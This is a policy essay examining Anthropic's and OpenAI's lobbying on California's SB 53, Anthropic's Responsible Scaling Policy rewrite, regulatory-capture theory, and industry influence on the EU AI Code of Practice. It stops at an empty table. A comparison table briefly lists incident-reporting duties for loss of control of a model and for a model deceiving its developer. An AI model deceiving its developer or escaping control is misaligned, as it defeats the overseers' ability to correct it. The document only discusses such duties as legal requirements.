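Anthropic spent $200,000 on lobbying over SB 53, according to state records cited by San Francisco Public Press. That is modest for the company, which spent nearly $2 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 alone (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). In October 2025, the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which raised sharper questions about what the company asked for in private (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025).

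Legislators weakened the bill on 29 August and again by 5 September, three days before Anthropic endorsed it. No public record shows who wanted each change. Wiener's communications director told San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had all taken part in the discussions. The newsroom requested documents that might show more, but Wiener did not respond and legislative officials declined to release them. State law exempts lawmakers' correspondence from disclosure.

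Anthropic accepted the narrower text, and its endorsement describes the summaries of internal risks as confidential. The California Assembly lists removing those assessments from public disclosure among the changes that narrowed the bill, but Anthropic's acceptance is not evidence that it requested the change. The final bill's company-size criteria were also narrower than the example Anthropic had suggested in July.

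Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who led the working group with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, later joined Anthropic. He was president of the Carnegie Endowment, the think tank whose researchers assessed the patchwork argument. On 21 January 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that selects members of Anthropic's board and whose trustees hold no financial stake in the company. Dastin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*, reported on 4 August that Cuéllar would become the company's first chief global affairs officer. This was about 16 months after the working group published its draft and ten months after Newsom signed SB 53. Anthropic said he stepped down from the Trust to take the job.

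### The Responsible Scaling Policy after SB 53

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, its own policy contained a much stronger promise than anything in the bill. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models.

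*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, points to an exception to this promise in a footnote, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic had also changed the policy before with little publicity. In May 2025, Obsolete reported in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company might have abandoned an early promise about ASL-4, a planned tier of stronger safeguards. Obsolete later clarified that a marked-up document on Anthropic's website discussed the change, although the page listing the policy's versions did not highlight it.

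On 19 December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53, California's AI safety law. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that it was the first major AI company to set out such a plan. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that the law ensured that developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". It also said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and might go beyond the law or differ from it.

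About two months later, Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy moved some of the most demanding measures to the industry list, including security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing model weights. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. In a statement reported by the news site Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

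Those were the pressures that Anthropic had said SB 53 would help to relieve. The law had been in force for nearly eight weeks.

Although the rewrite weakened parts of the policy, Williams and Freund found that Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had in place. It added Risk Reports, published every three to six months, and a public list of non-binding safety goals. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, because they preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They also warned that Anthropic would largely be grading its own work. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it considered this appropriate, which is a much weaker position than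 a commitment to pause.

SB 53 seems to have done almost nothing to prevent the rewrite. The law holds a developer to the framework it publishes for legal purposes, and Anthropic says in a footnote that it meets SB 53's requirements through separate documents. Even if the company had used one document for both purposes, it could have made the same change by publishing the new version with a justification within 30 days, and Version 3.0 contains a justification.

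SB 53 may also have affected which risks Anthropic's documents cover. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 no longer covers radiological or nuclear weapons or mentions cyber operations. The compliance framework Anthropic described in December covers all of them. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes such weapons and cyberattacks, so Anthropic cannot simply drop them from that framework as it did from its voluntary policy.

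If a state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, the company also has a reason to keep ambitious promises out of it. Anthropic had a more innocent reason to keep its framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which uses a broader concept of catastrophe than the statute does. Even so, SB 53's duty to follow a published framework does not cover promises made only in the Responsible Scaling Policy. California could still act against materially false statements about catastrophic risk, wherever the company made them.

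Anthropic was therefore right about disclosure but too optimistic about safety. Under SB 53, a large developer must keep publishing a framework and explain any material change to it, but it can still promise less than before as long as it does so openly.

### Making each state law stricter than the last

Williams and Freund argued that if competition makes it too difficult for one company to act alone, Anthropic should press harder for rules that bind everyone. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was doing more of this. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told WIRED that the 2025 laws were an important start but that AI had advanced since then. He said disclosure and self-reporting were "no longer sufficient safety measures" for the most capable systems.

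Fernandez said much the same to Politico in July. *The State AI Law War* (Tokmakov, 2026), a California lawyer's commentary on Politico's report, describes Anthropic's strategy as a ratchet, in which each state requires more than the one before. Anthropic supported California's law, then New York's, then the Illinois law with its independent audits. It then supported a Massachusetts bill that Fernandez said "raises the bar" and that OpenAI and Google opposed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

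Anthropic's plan to raise requirements over time differs from OpenAI's reverse federalism, under which states would converge on the same rules. The two plans can still lead the companies to support the same bill, as they did in Illinois. Requirements have also risen less steadily than Anthropic's plan suggests. New York's law ended up following California's closely, and the Illinois audit requirement does not take effect until January 2028.

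How much the strategy burdens Anthropic depends on the step. SB 53 added some paperwork and legal exposure, but the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is about half of what the company spent on federal lobbying in a single quarter. The Illinois audits add to the burden, but NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards, and Anthropic's policy already provides for an annual outside review of its main procedural commitments. A company that already has such reviews will probably find the audits easier than one that doesn't.

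Other positions are harder to explain by how little they would burden Anthropic. Gizmodo reported that the company backed a safety bill in Illinois and opposed a competing bill that Fernandez described as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". A broad shield against liability would presumably have protected Anthropic too. The company has also asked for more outside scrutiny than its own policy guarantees. Version 3.0 of that policy requires an independent review of a Risk Report only when a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has heavily redacted the report. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's June 2026 federal framework, would make independent review a regular duty.

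Fernandez told WIRED that only the federal government, not the states, should be able to block an unsafe model, though he called this an evolving conversation. The kind of state law Anthropic supports would let outsiders check a developer's safety work but leave the decision to release with the developer. WIRED also noted that Anthropic had not mounted a comparable state campaign on job losses, data centres or the effects of chatbots on children, issues that American voters raise more often. Fernandez replied that the company was already discussing such issues with legislators.

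Anthropic's federal lobbying has made some supporters of strict regulation doubt the strategy. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's proposal. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a post that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

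## The case that these requests protect the companies making them

OpenAI and Anthropic say their requests would serve the public. Their critics think the requests mainly protect the two companies, but disagree about how. Safety advocates argue that matching new laws to existing rules spreads weak requirements and makes them hard to replace, so legislators should pass stricter ones. Opponents of regulation argue that the rules burden smaller rivals, so legislators should pass fewer rules or none.

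An amendment that addresses one complaint can make the other worse. In July 2025 a California Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 to avoid overburdening smaller startups, and by September legislators had raised it to $500 million. The higher threshold spared more potential rivals of OpenAI and Anthropic, but it also exempted more developers from having to publish a safety framework.

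### Why a company might want regulation

Both complaints rest on the idea of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself at the public's expense. The Chicago economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), though Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* notes that he never used the phrase. He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly in its favour. In his account, American oil refiners sought import quotas instead of a cash subsidy because they would have had to share the cash with every new refiner. He concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to control the entry of new firms.

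A company can also benefit from a rule that seems to have nothing to do with competition. By the early 1930s every US state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck only half the usual payload if it served two or more railway stations and so competed with the trains. Comparing the states, Stigler found looser limits where railways mostly hauled freight over long distances and faced less competition from trucks. But he also found looser limits where the roads were better, so the pattern was consistent with states protecting their highways as well as protecting the railways.

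Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained how a company can profit from a rule that costs it money. Suppose a rule adds $1 per unit to the market leader's costs and $4 to its small rivals' costs. The rivals cut back and the market price rises by $2, so the leader earns an extra dollar on each unit it still sells. In general, the leader gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does. Salop and Scheffman noted that a mandatory product standard might shut out rivals at almost no cost to the leader.

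Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984) cautioned in a sequel about regulation, *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, that a rule can help consumers and still enrich the firms that wanted it. They also proposed testing whether a rule is a plausible way to raise rivals' costs and increase profits. If it is not, this kind of self-interest cannot explain the rule, though that would not prove that the rule serves the public.

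Good rules can favour large firms too. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can more easily afford to prove that a medicine is safe and effective. The 2010 Dodd-Frank reforms were meant to make banks safer, but their costs drove many smaller banks out of business.

Much of the work that AI safety laws require is a fixed cost. Writing a safety framework, for example, costs roughly the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a billion. *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, points out that the traditional theory of raising rivals' costs concentrated on costs that grow with output. A fixed cost gives an existing rival little reason to sell less, but it can discourage a new one from entering the market. The laws are therefore most likely to create a barrier at the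 point where a growing developer first becomes subject to them.

### How weak rules could spread

Safety advocates can make a strong case that these requests protect the companies making them, even if no company wants to keep startups out. A company that expects some regulation can support a law it already complies with. Once a governor signs it, politicians can claim a victory, and the pressure for a stronger law eases. If a second state copies the law, a third state that wants to go further has to answer the complaint that it is creating a patchwork of state rules.

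San Francisco Public Press argued much of this case in early 2026, while New York was rewriting the RAISE Act. It described closely matched state laws as "almost as good" for large technology companies as the single national standard their lobbyists had failed to get. A state that copies another's law also copies its gaps. SB 53 requires developers to report the theft of a model's weights only once the theft has led to harm, which may be too late for the state to prevent anything, and New York adopted the same limit.

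*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society, held in January and February 2024. Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none, and they worried less about barriers to entry. But a former congressional staffer described something close to a harmonization request, saying that large companies might want to write their existing practices into law, which would spare them new spending on compliance and force competitors "to be operating at that level."

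Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. An economist thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model cost a billion dollars. Another expert said developers were not seeking such barriers because they had not yet commercialized their products successfully. That reason no longer holds. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* Kahn (2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $65 billion. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy, but they spoke before any state had enacted a frontier safety law.

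Newer research also suggests that AI companies resist rules more often than they ask for them. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identified 249 instances of tactics that can lead to regulatory capture in 100 news articles. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of the articles. However, the study provides little evidence about harmonization requests, because three-quarters of the articles came from periods that ended in March 2025, months before the European Commission published the final Code of Practice and California enacted SB 53. The researchers also had to settle many disagreements about what counted, since the two people reading each article initially chose exactly the same tactics for only 21 articles.

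The weak-rules argument depends on what would have happened otherwise. Without SB 53, California might have passed a stricter law or no law at all.

### Why an endorsement reveals little about motive

Suppose a developer expects a template law, one that copies what it already does, to cost it 2 units. It expects a strict law to cost 20 and no law to cost nothing.

| Outcome | Cost to the developer | Odds if it stays out | Odds if it backs the template |
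|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 0 | 50% | 10% |
| Template law | 2 | 0% | 80% |
| Strict law | 20 | 50% | 10% |
| **Expected cost** | | **10** | **3.6** |

If the developer stays out, its expected cost is half of 20, or 10. If it backs the template, its expected cost is 0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 20, or 3.6. Backing the template saves it 6.4 units even though it would prefer no law, so self-interest alone can explain the endorsement.

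The result depends on how likely a strict law is without the developer's involvement. If the chance were below 18%, the developer would do better by staying out. It is hard to say whether the chance in California in 2025 was above or below a threshold like this. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 the year before, but New York's legislature had just passed a bill that would have banned the release of some dangerous models.

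Concern for safety can explain the same endorsement. Suppose the strict law would bring 10 units of public benefit and the template would bring 6. With the same odds, the expected benefit is 5 if the developer stays out and 5.8 if it backs the template. A developer that cared only about the public would also back the template, as long as it thought the template would deliver more than half the benefit of the strict law.

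Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, gave the public-interest version of the argument in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*. He wrote, as Anthropic had, that competition pushes developers to cut back on safety. A legal minimum relieves that pressure by making the careless competitor spend more. This also raises a rival's costs, so the public-interest theory and the theory of raising rivals' costs can describe the same law.

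The R Street Institute applies the older idea of "Bootleggers and Baptists" to AI. The name comes from bans on Sunday liquor sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because the bans increased their sales. R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. A developer could have both moral and commercial motives, and its employees might disagree about which matters more.

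A developer's response to a stricter bill that could pass is better evidence of its motives. In the example, a developer that cared only about its costs would fight the strict bill and offer the template instead, while one that cared only about the public would prefer the strict bill. Real cases are harder to interpret, because a company can sincerely believe that a strict bill is badly designed, as Anthropic said about parts of SB 1047. Supporting a stricter bill also proves little if the company can comply cheaply. Even so, OpenAI's August 2026 request to toughen SB 53 and the companies' split over a Massachusetts bill are better evidence than any endorsement of SB 53.

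### Sacks's accusation and Anthropic's reply

The best-known version of the barrier argument came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser. On 14 October 2025 he replied to a post by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Pietsch reported that Sacks accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem."

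Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Anthropic's chief executive published a longer reply, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), which addressed the charge directly without naming Sacks. Amodei pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that tens of thousands of startups used Anthropic's products, so damaging them "makes no sense for us."

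The point about customers is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic could want to help startups that build products on its model while holding back those that compete with it by training their own frontier models. The exemption is a much better answer because it covers both kinds of startup, and it is more generous than the $100 million cut-off in Anthropic's own template.

Sacks also exaggerated Anthropic's role, at least in California. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists three advocacy groups as sponsors of SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed the bill only in the last week the legislature considered it.

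Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries hard to design proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, accepted that large companies probably find it easier to comply with rules, as restaurant chains do. But he noted that San Francisco regulates restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. The comparison is limited because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. For a new developer, the price of computing power is likely to be a much bigger obstacle than SB 53.

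Sacks also warned that a federal AI agency would be a "DMV for AI", where models would wait in line for approval. SB 53 does not require approval, so the objection applies to other proposals.

Wei and colleagues point out that accusations of capture can also be self-serving. Investors in new AI companies would save money if states passed fewer rules. Sacks may still be right, but that incentive is a reason to check his claim against the law's text.

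### Which competitors SB 53 affects

The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), treats companies very differently depending on their computing power and revenue. These are hypothetical cases:

| Company | Duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| A startup that builds an app on another company's model | None |
| A developer with $600 million in revenue whose models all stay below 10^26 operations | None |
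| A developer above 10^26 operations with $50 million in revenue | Basic transparency reports, incident reports, truthful statements about catastrophic risk and whistleblower protection |
| The same small developer, owned by a company with $5 billion in revenue | All duties, because the law counts the owner's revenue |
| An independent developer above 10^26 operations with $600 million in revenue | All duties |

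The basic transparency report requires little more than a product page might contain, such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. A startup that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model also seems to be exempt, because a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold.

SB 53 adds to the leading developers' costs and leaves those of small competitors almost unchanged, so it fails the test Salop and colleagues proposed, at least as a way to hold back small rivals. The competitors it burdens are other large developers, especially any that previously published little about safety. Making them publish more was one of the law's stated purposes.

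The exemption is consistent with Stigler's observation that small firms often do better in politics than in the market. Under the American oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8%. An exemption for small firms is good evidence against a barrier to entry, but it does not show that the industry did not help weaken the rest of the law.

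### The cost of crossing the line

A developer that grows past $500 million in revenue takes on all the remaining duties together. It gets some warning, because the law uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A developer that passes the threshold in mid-2026 does not become a large developer until January 2027.

There is little good evidence on what the change would cost. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), warns that supporters of safety laws tend to play down such costs. In an earlier exercise for AEI, the paper's author compared official estimates with those of language models. The official estimate for a proposed federal reporting rule on frontier AI was 333 hours of work, while the models' first-year estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours.

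Even the highest figure, 1,140 hours, would cost $228,000 at an assumed $200 an hour, which is less than 0.05% of $500 million in revenue. SB 53 requires more than that federal rule would have, but even ten times the cost would be less than 0.5% of revenue. Developers can also keep the cost down by promising only modest safeguards, which is what safety advocates dislike about the law.

The barrier argument could deserve more weight under stricter rules. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that OpenAI's tighter controls on training had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and needed a meaningful amount of computing power. Darren Kimura of AI Squared, who had warned of a "moat" around established companies, also counted internal policies and review committees among the costs. If California required controls like OpenAI's, a developer just above the threshold might have to build many of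 the same systems with far less revenue. The argument would still not apply to companies below the threshold.

### Rich developers with little revenue

The revenue threshold also exempts some companies that could easily afford to comply. A new developer could raise several billion dollars from investors and train a model as capable as OpenAI's, but if it sold almost nothing for a year, it would not have to publish a safety framework or send California summaries of the risks from using the model internally. San Francisco Public Press criticised New York's revised law for the same gap, because its revenue test ignores venture funding and the cost of training.

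Anthropic's template offered a way to close the gap in California's definition of a large developer, since a company could also qualify by spending $1 billion on research or capital. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. The Department of Technology must advise each year on whether the definition covers "well-resourced" developers. Adding a spending test would cover more of the leading companies' challengers, but a company that can spend $1 billion on research can afford to write a safety framework.

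Rules based on a model's abilities pose a harder problem. Quartz (2026) reported that in July 2026 Amodei called for mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He would exempt less capable models from startups and universities. A small developer with a highly capable model would therefore need the same tests as Anthropic, and one that gave its model away would have no sales to help pay for them. Sacks's warning about queues has more force here than against SB 53. But a small company's model can be just as dangerous as a large one's, so exempting small developers from the tests could defeat their purpose.

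## Whether the copied rules ask more than the companies already did

The charge that matching rules protect the companies is strongest if those rules added little to what the companies already did. SB 53 and the EU Code both took their outline from documents the companies had already written. SB 53 mostly turned the companies' promises into legal duties, while the Code required more in how a company tests its models and decides whether to go ahead with them.

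### From company policies to law

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and several other developers wrote similar documents. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, twenty companies promised to have safety frameworks. CSIS counts the Seoul commitments among the two lightest of the nine schemes it compared, and thinks they were probably negotiated with the companies in the weeks before the summit.

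California's law is based fairly directly on those promises. SB 53 originally dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On 8 July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener amended the bill to add the transparency duties. The next day his office said in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that these duties "codify voluntary agreements made by leading AI developers", and linked to the Seoul commitments. After the bill passed, his office wrote in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision* that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field".

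Wiener's office presented this as a strength. The same press release quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said there were "fewer legal requirements on these companies than we do on sandwich shops". With so few legal requirements in place, even a law that copies company policy adds to them.

Some of the shared material came from elsewhere. CSIS traces the American threshold of 10^26 operations to President Biden's 2023 executive order. Some experts were also involved with more than one text. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then chaired one of the Code's working groups. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair on the Code and a co-author of the expert report behind SB 53. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists Marta Ziosi as another vice-chair, and she later helped write the Carnegie Endowment's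 guide to SB 53.

The similarity between the rules and company practice therefore doesn't prove that companies dictated the rules. But CSIS also found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Companies could benefit from that pattern without drafting any of the bills.

### Who had access to the Code's drafters

In September 2024, the European Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to write the Code, with feedback from about 1,000 participants (Euronews, 2025). They released drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, before the final text came out on 10 July 2025 (Freshfields, *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

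Germany's parliamentary lobby register, the Lobbyregister (2024), shows that Google's German subsidiary filed six papers on the Code, the first on 23 October 2024, before the Code had a first draft. Google's stated aim was to make sure the Code contained workable obligations in line with the AI Act.

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory with the German group LobbyControl, gives the fullest account of the lobbying. It draws on confidential lobby papers and interviews with insiders. Both groups campaign against corporate influence, so their conclusions are predictable, but much of the detail is specific. Model developers had their own workshops with the working group chairs. The reported invitation list included fifteen American companies, nearly half the total.

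The other 350 or so organisations could not attend these workshops. Sources told the investigators that participants never received the minutes, despite a commitment to share them. In the larger meetings, people outside the companies submitted questions in advance through an app and could not unmute themselves. The AI Office held one workshop for civil society, after the third draft, and a participant recalled hearing that only minor changes were still possible.

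Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". It was right about the headcount. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Corporate Europe Observatory that he saw the process as a compromise, in which the Commission included civil society, though the AI Act did not require it, and gave the companies direct access. Technical rules are also hard to write without talking to the few firms that do the work, which would justify the workshops but not the missing minutes.

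The imbalance seems to have grown towards the end. On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading American companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission.

The two campaign groups also objected to the consultants who supported the drafting, and took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June 2025 (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). One of them, the French firm Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award while working on the Code. This is weaker evidence of influence, because insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants organised meetings and summarised written feedback, and Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, said such ties did not automatically amount to a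 conflict of interest.

### What industry asked for, and what it got

SIIA, an American software trade association, lobbied for harmonization. It asked the drafters to build the Code on existing standards, including the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, the G7's code of conduct for AI and the work of the national AI safety institutes. It said this would reduce the burden on companies.

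More often, companies asked for the Code to go no further than the AI Act. Meta, Google and Microsoft all complained that it went beyond the Act's scope, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The Code was meant to specify what the Act leaves vague, so limiting it to the Act's wording would have left most choices about testing and risk to the companies.

Several requests succeeded by the third draft. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move from the risks that companies must assess to an optional list, and the third draft made that change. It also softened the copyright rules, replacing a duty to carry out due diligence on other people's datasets with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them.

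Two competitors submitted the same sentence and the next draft made the change they requested, so the companies probably had some influence. The sequence does not prove it, though. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had warned that significant changes were likely and that nothing in the text was settled, and the drafters might have moved discrimination for reasons of their own.

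After the third draft of the GPAI Code appeared in March 2025, however, industry bodies objected to "burdensome" external risk assessments, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*. Twelve European digital associations called the draft "encouraging" but still insufficient, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the German lobby register, argues against making external assessment compulsory. Its first point is that the AI Act lets a company choose internal or external testing. Its second is that compulsory external assessment would use up scarce staff for an uncertain gain, because the science of evaluation is young, few outsiders are qualified, and there is no agreed way to tell whether an outside test is valid. The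 paper proposes that the Code merely encourage external assessment, and only if the model poses new risks, the company lacks the expertise to assess them itself, and it can find qualified assessors.

The shortage of assessors is a real problem, but the condition about expertise is much harder to accept. The largest developers employ many of the people who know most about testing these models, so they could nearly always say they had enough expertise, even though their models most need an outside check. According to CSIS, Bengio responded that companies should not "grade their own homework".

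WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation, thought the third draft already contained too many concessions, because a company could avoid external assessment by citing its internal expertise or a "similarly safe" model. The final Code kept the exception for similar models and has another for companies that cannot find suitable experts, but it no longer exempts companies for having internal expertise. The text seems to have become stricter between March and July on external assessment, the demand that industry fought hardest in the safety chapter.

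The unsigned paper also proposed taking harmful manipulation off the compulsory list, on the grounds that it depends on how a product uses a model, but the final Code kept manipulation as one of the four risks that every signatory must assess.

Companies did get more discretion elsewhere. The law firm Paul Weiss, in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, found that the final version "stripped back" the detail on what a safety framework should contain and relied more on general principles. It suggested that the Commission might be hoping that the market will reach a consensus. If so, the companies will again supply the standard they have to meet.

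In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, Küsters warned that the Code could become a document that "merely legitimizes existing practices". Lobbying made the Code weaker than it might have been, but the final text still requires more than companies were already doing. A company must set its risk tiers in advance and bring in outsiders by default, neither of which was standard practice.

### Signing, signing in part and refusing

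OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Meta had made up its mind early. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Meta's confidential paper on the second draft called the text "regulatory overreach" and a "significant threat to AI innovation in the EU", and that Meta's top lobbyist threatened that the company wouldn't sign without significant changes. Nemitz and Oueslati say Meta refused outright in February 2025, five months before the final text. Either way, Meta was objecting to drafts. Google and Microsoft made much the same complaint about the Code's scope and signed anyway, so the complaint alone can't explain Meta's decision not to sign.

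xAI's choice is interesting because it accepted the chapter on catastrophic risk and left out the ones on transparency and copyright. One person who followed the negotiations for an AI governance nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". xAI may have found the safety duties the easiest part to live with, which would fit the suspicion that they were close to existing practice. It's a single company, though, and it had to comply with the AI Act in any case.

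Every company had some leverage because it could refuse to sign. A civil society representative said that a Code without the big companies' signatures would be "a joke", and Nemitz and Oueslati argue that officials had come to measure the Code's success by who signed. They thought the Commission had more bargaining power than it was using. A company that doesn't sign has to prove that its own methods are equally good, which takes considerable effort. The Commission could also have given the Code general validity without anyone's signature, and would have had less reason to bargain if it had been willing to do so.

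### How SB 53 shrank before it passed

In July 2025, California's legislature was considering a stronger version of the bill. The most visible losses since then were the audits and the $10 million maximum penalty, but some of the smaller changes matter as much because they determine what the state will learn about. Readers can compare the versions in the July and September analyses by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

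| Subject | Bill of 8 July 2025 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Report any unauthorized access | Report only if it leads to death or injury |
| Loss of control of a model | Report if it causes death, injury or financial damage | Report only if it causes death or injury, or a catastrophe |
| A model that deceives its developer | Report any case outside a test designed to provoke it | Report only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
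| Risks from internal use | Publish the assessments | Send the state confidential summaries |
| Outside evaluators | Disclose how much access they had, and any limits on what they could say | Disclose how far they took part |
| Releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk | Publish the reasons for the decision | No such requirement in the transparency report |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Only employees responsible for safety risks |
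| False statements about catastrophic risk | Prohibited | Prohibited, unless made reasonably and in good faith |
| Size of a catastrophe | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured | More than 50 |

The last row is an exception to the trend because the lower number widened the law. San Francisco Public Press reported that committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had questioned the figure of 100 at a hearing. The final version also gave small frontier developers some basic duties, whereas the amendments proposed in July would have exempted any company below the revenue threshold.

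The change on stolen weights is probably the most damaging. Someone with a model's weights can train away its safeguards, as Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of the bill, explained to San Francisco Public Press. Under the final text, a foreign intelligence service could steal a developer's most dangerous model and the developer would have no duty to tell California.

The whistleblower section of SB 53 shrank in early September. Early drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, but the final one covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a safety employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that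 it has broken the Act. Nobody has to have been hurt, so San Francisco Public Press seems too harsh in concluding that the law generally protects people only once harm has occurred. But an engineer outside the safety team who notices the same danger gets no protection from SB 53.

### What the record shows about who asked

The committee said the amendments were meant "to address opposition concerns". The registered opponents were trade associations. In a joint letter, TechNet and two other groups thanked the legislature for the recent changes and asked for more. They argued, for example, that companies should not have to justify what they redact, and that 15 days might be too short to establish the facts of an incident.

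The best evidence on whistleblowers comes from Sunny Gandhi of Encode, another of the bill's sponsors, who told San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. He did not name the companies. He had some sympathy with them, and worried that very broad protection would invite people to use it unfairly.

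Wiener had also written to several AI companies over the summer to ask for ways to improve the bill. His spokesman said that Anthropic provided "technical assistance" and that the senator held discussions with TechNet. Industry as a whole pushed for a narrower bill and got one, but there is no public record of who wanted each change, so it would be unfair to blame any particular company for the missing audits or the rule on stolen weights.

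### Duty by duty

| Duty | Company practice before the rules | Code of Practice | SB 53 | New in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
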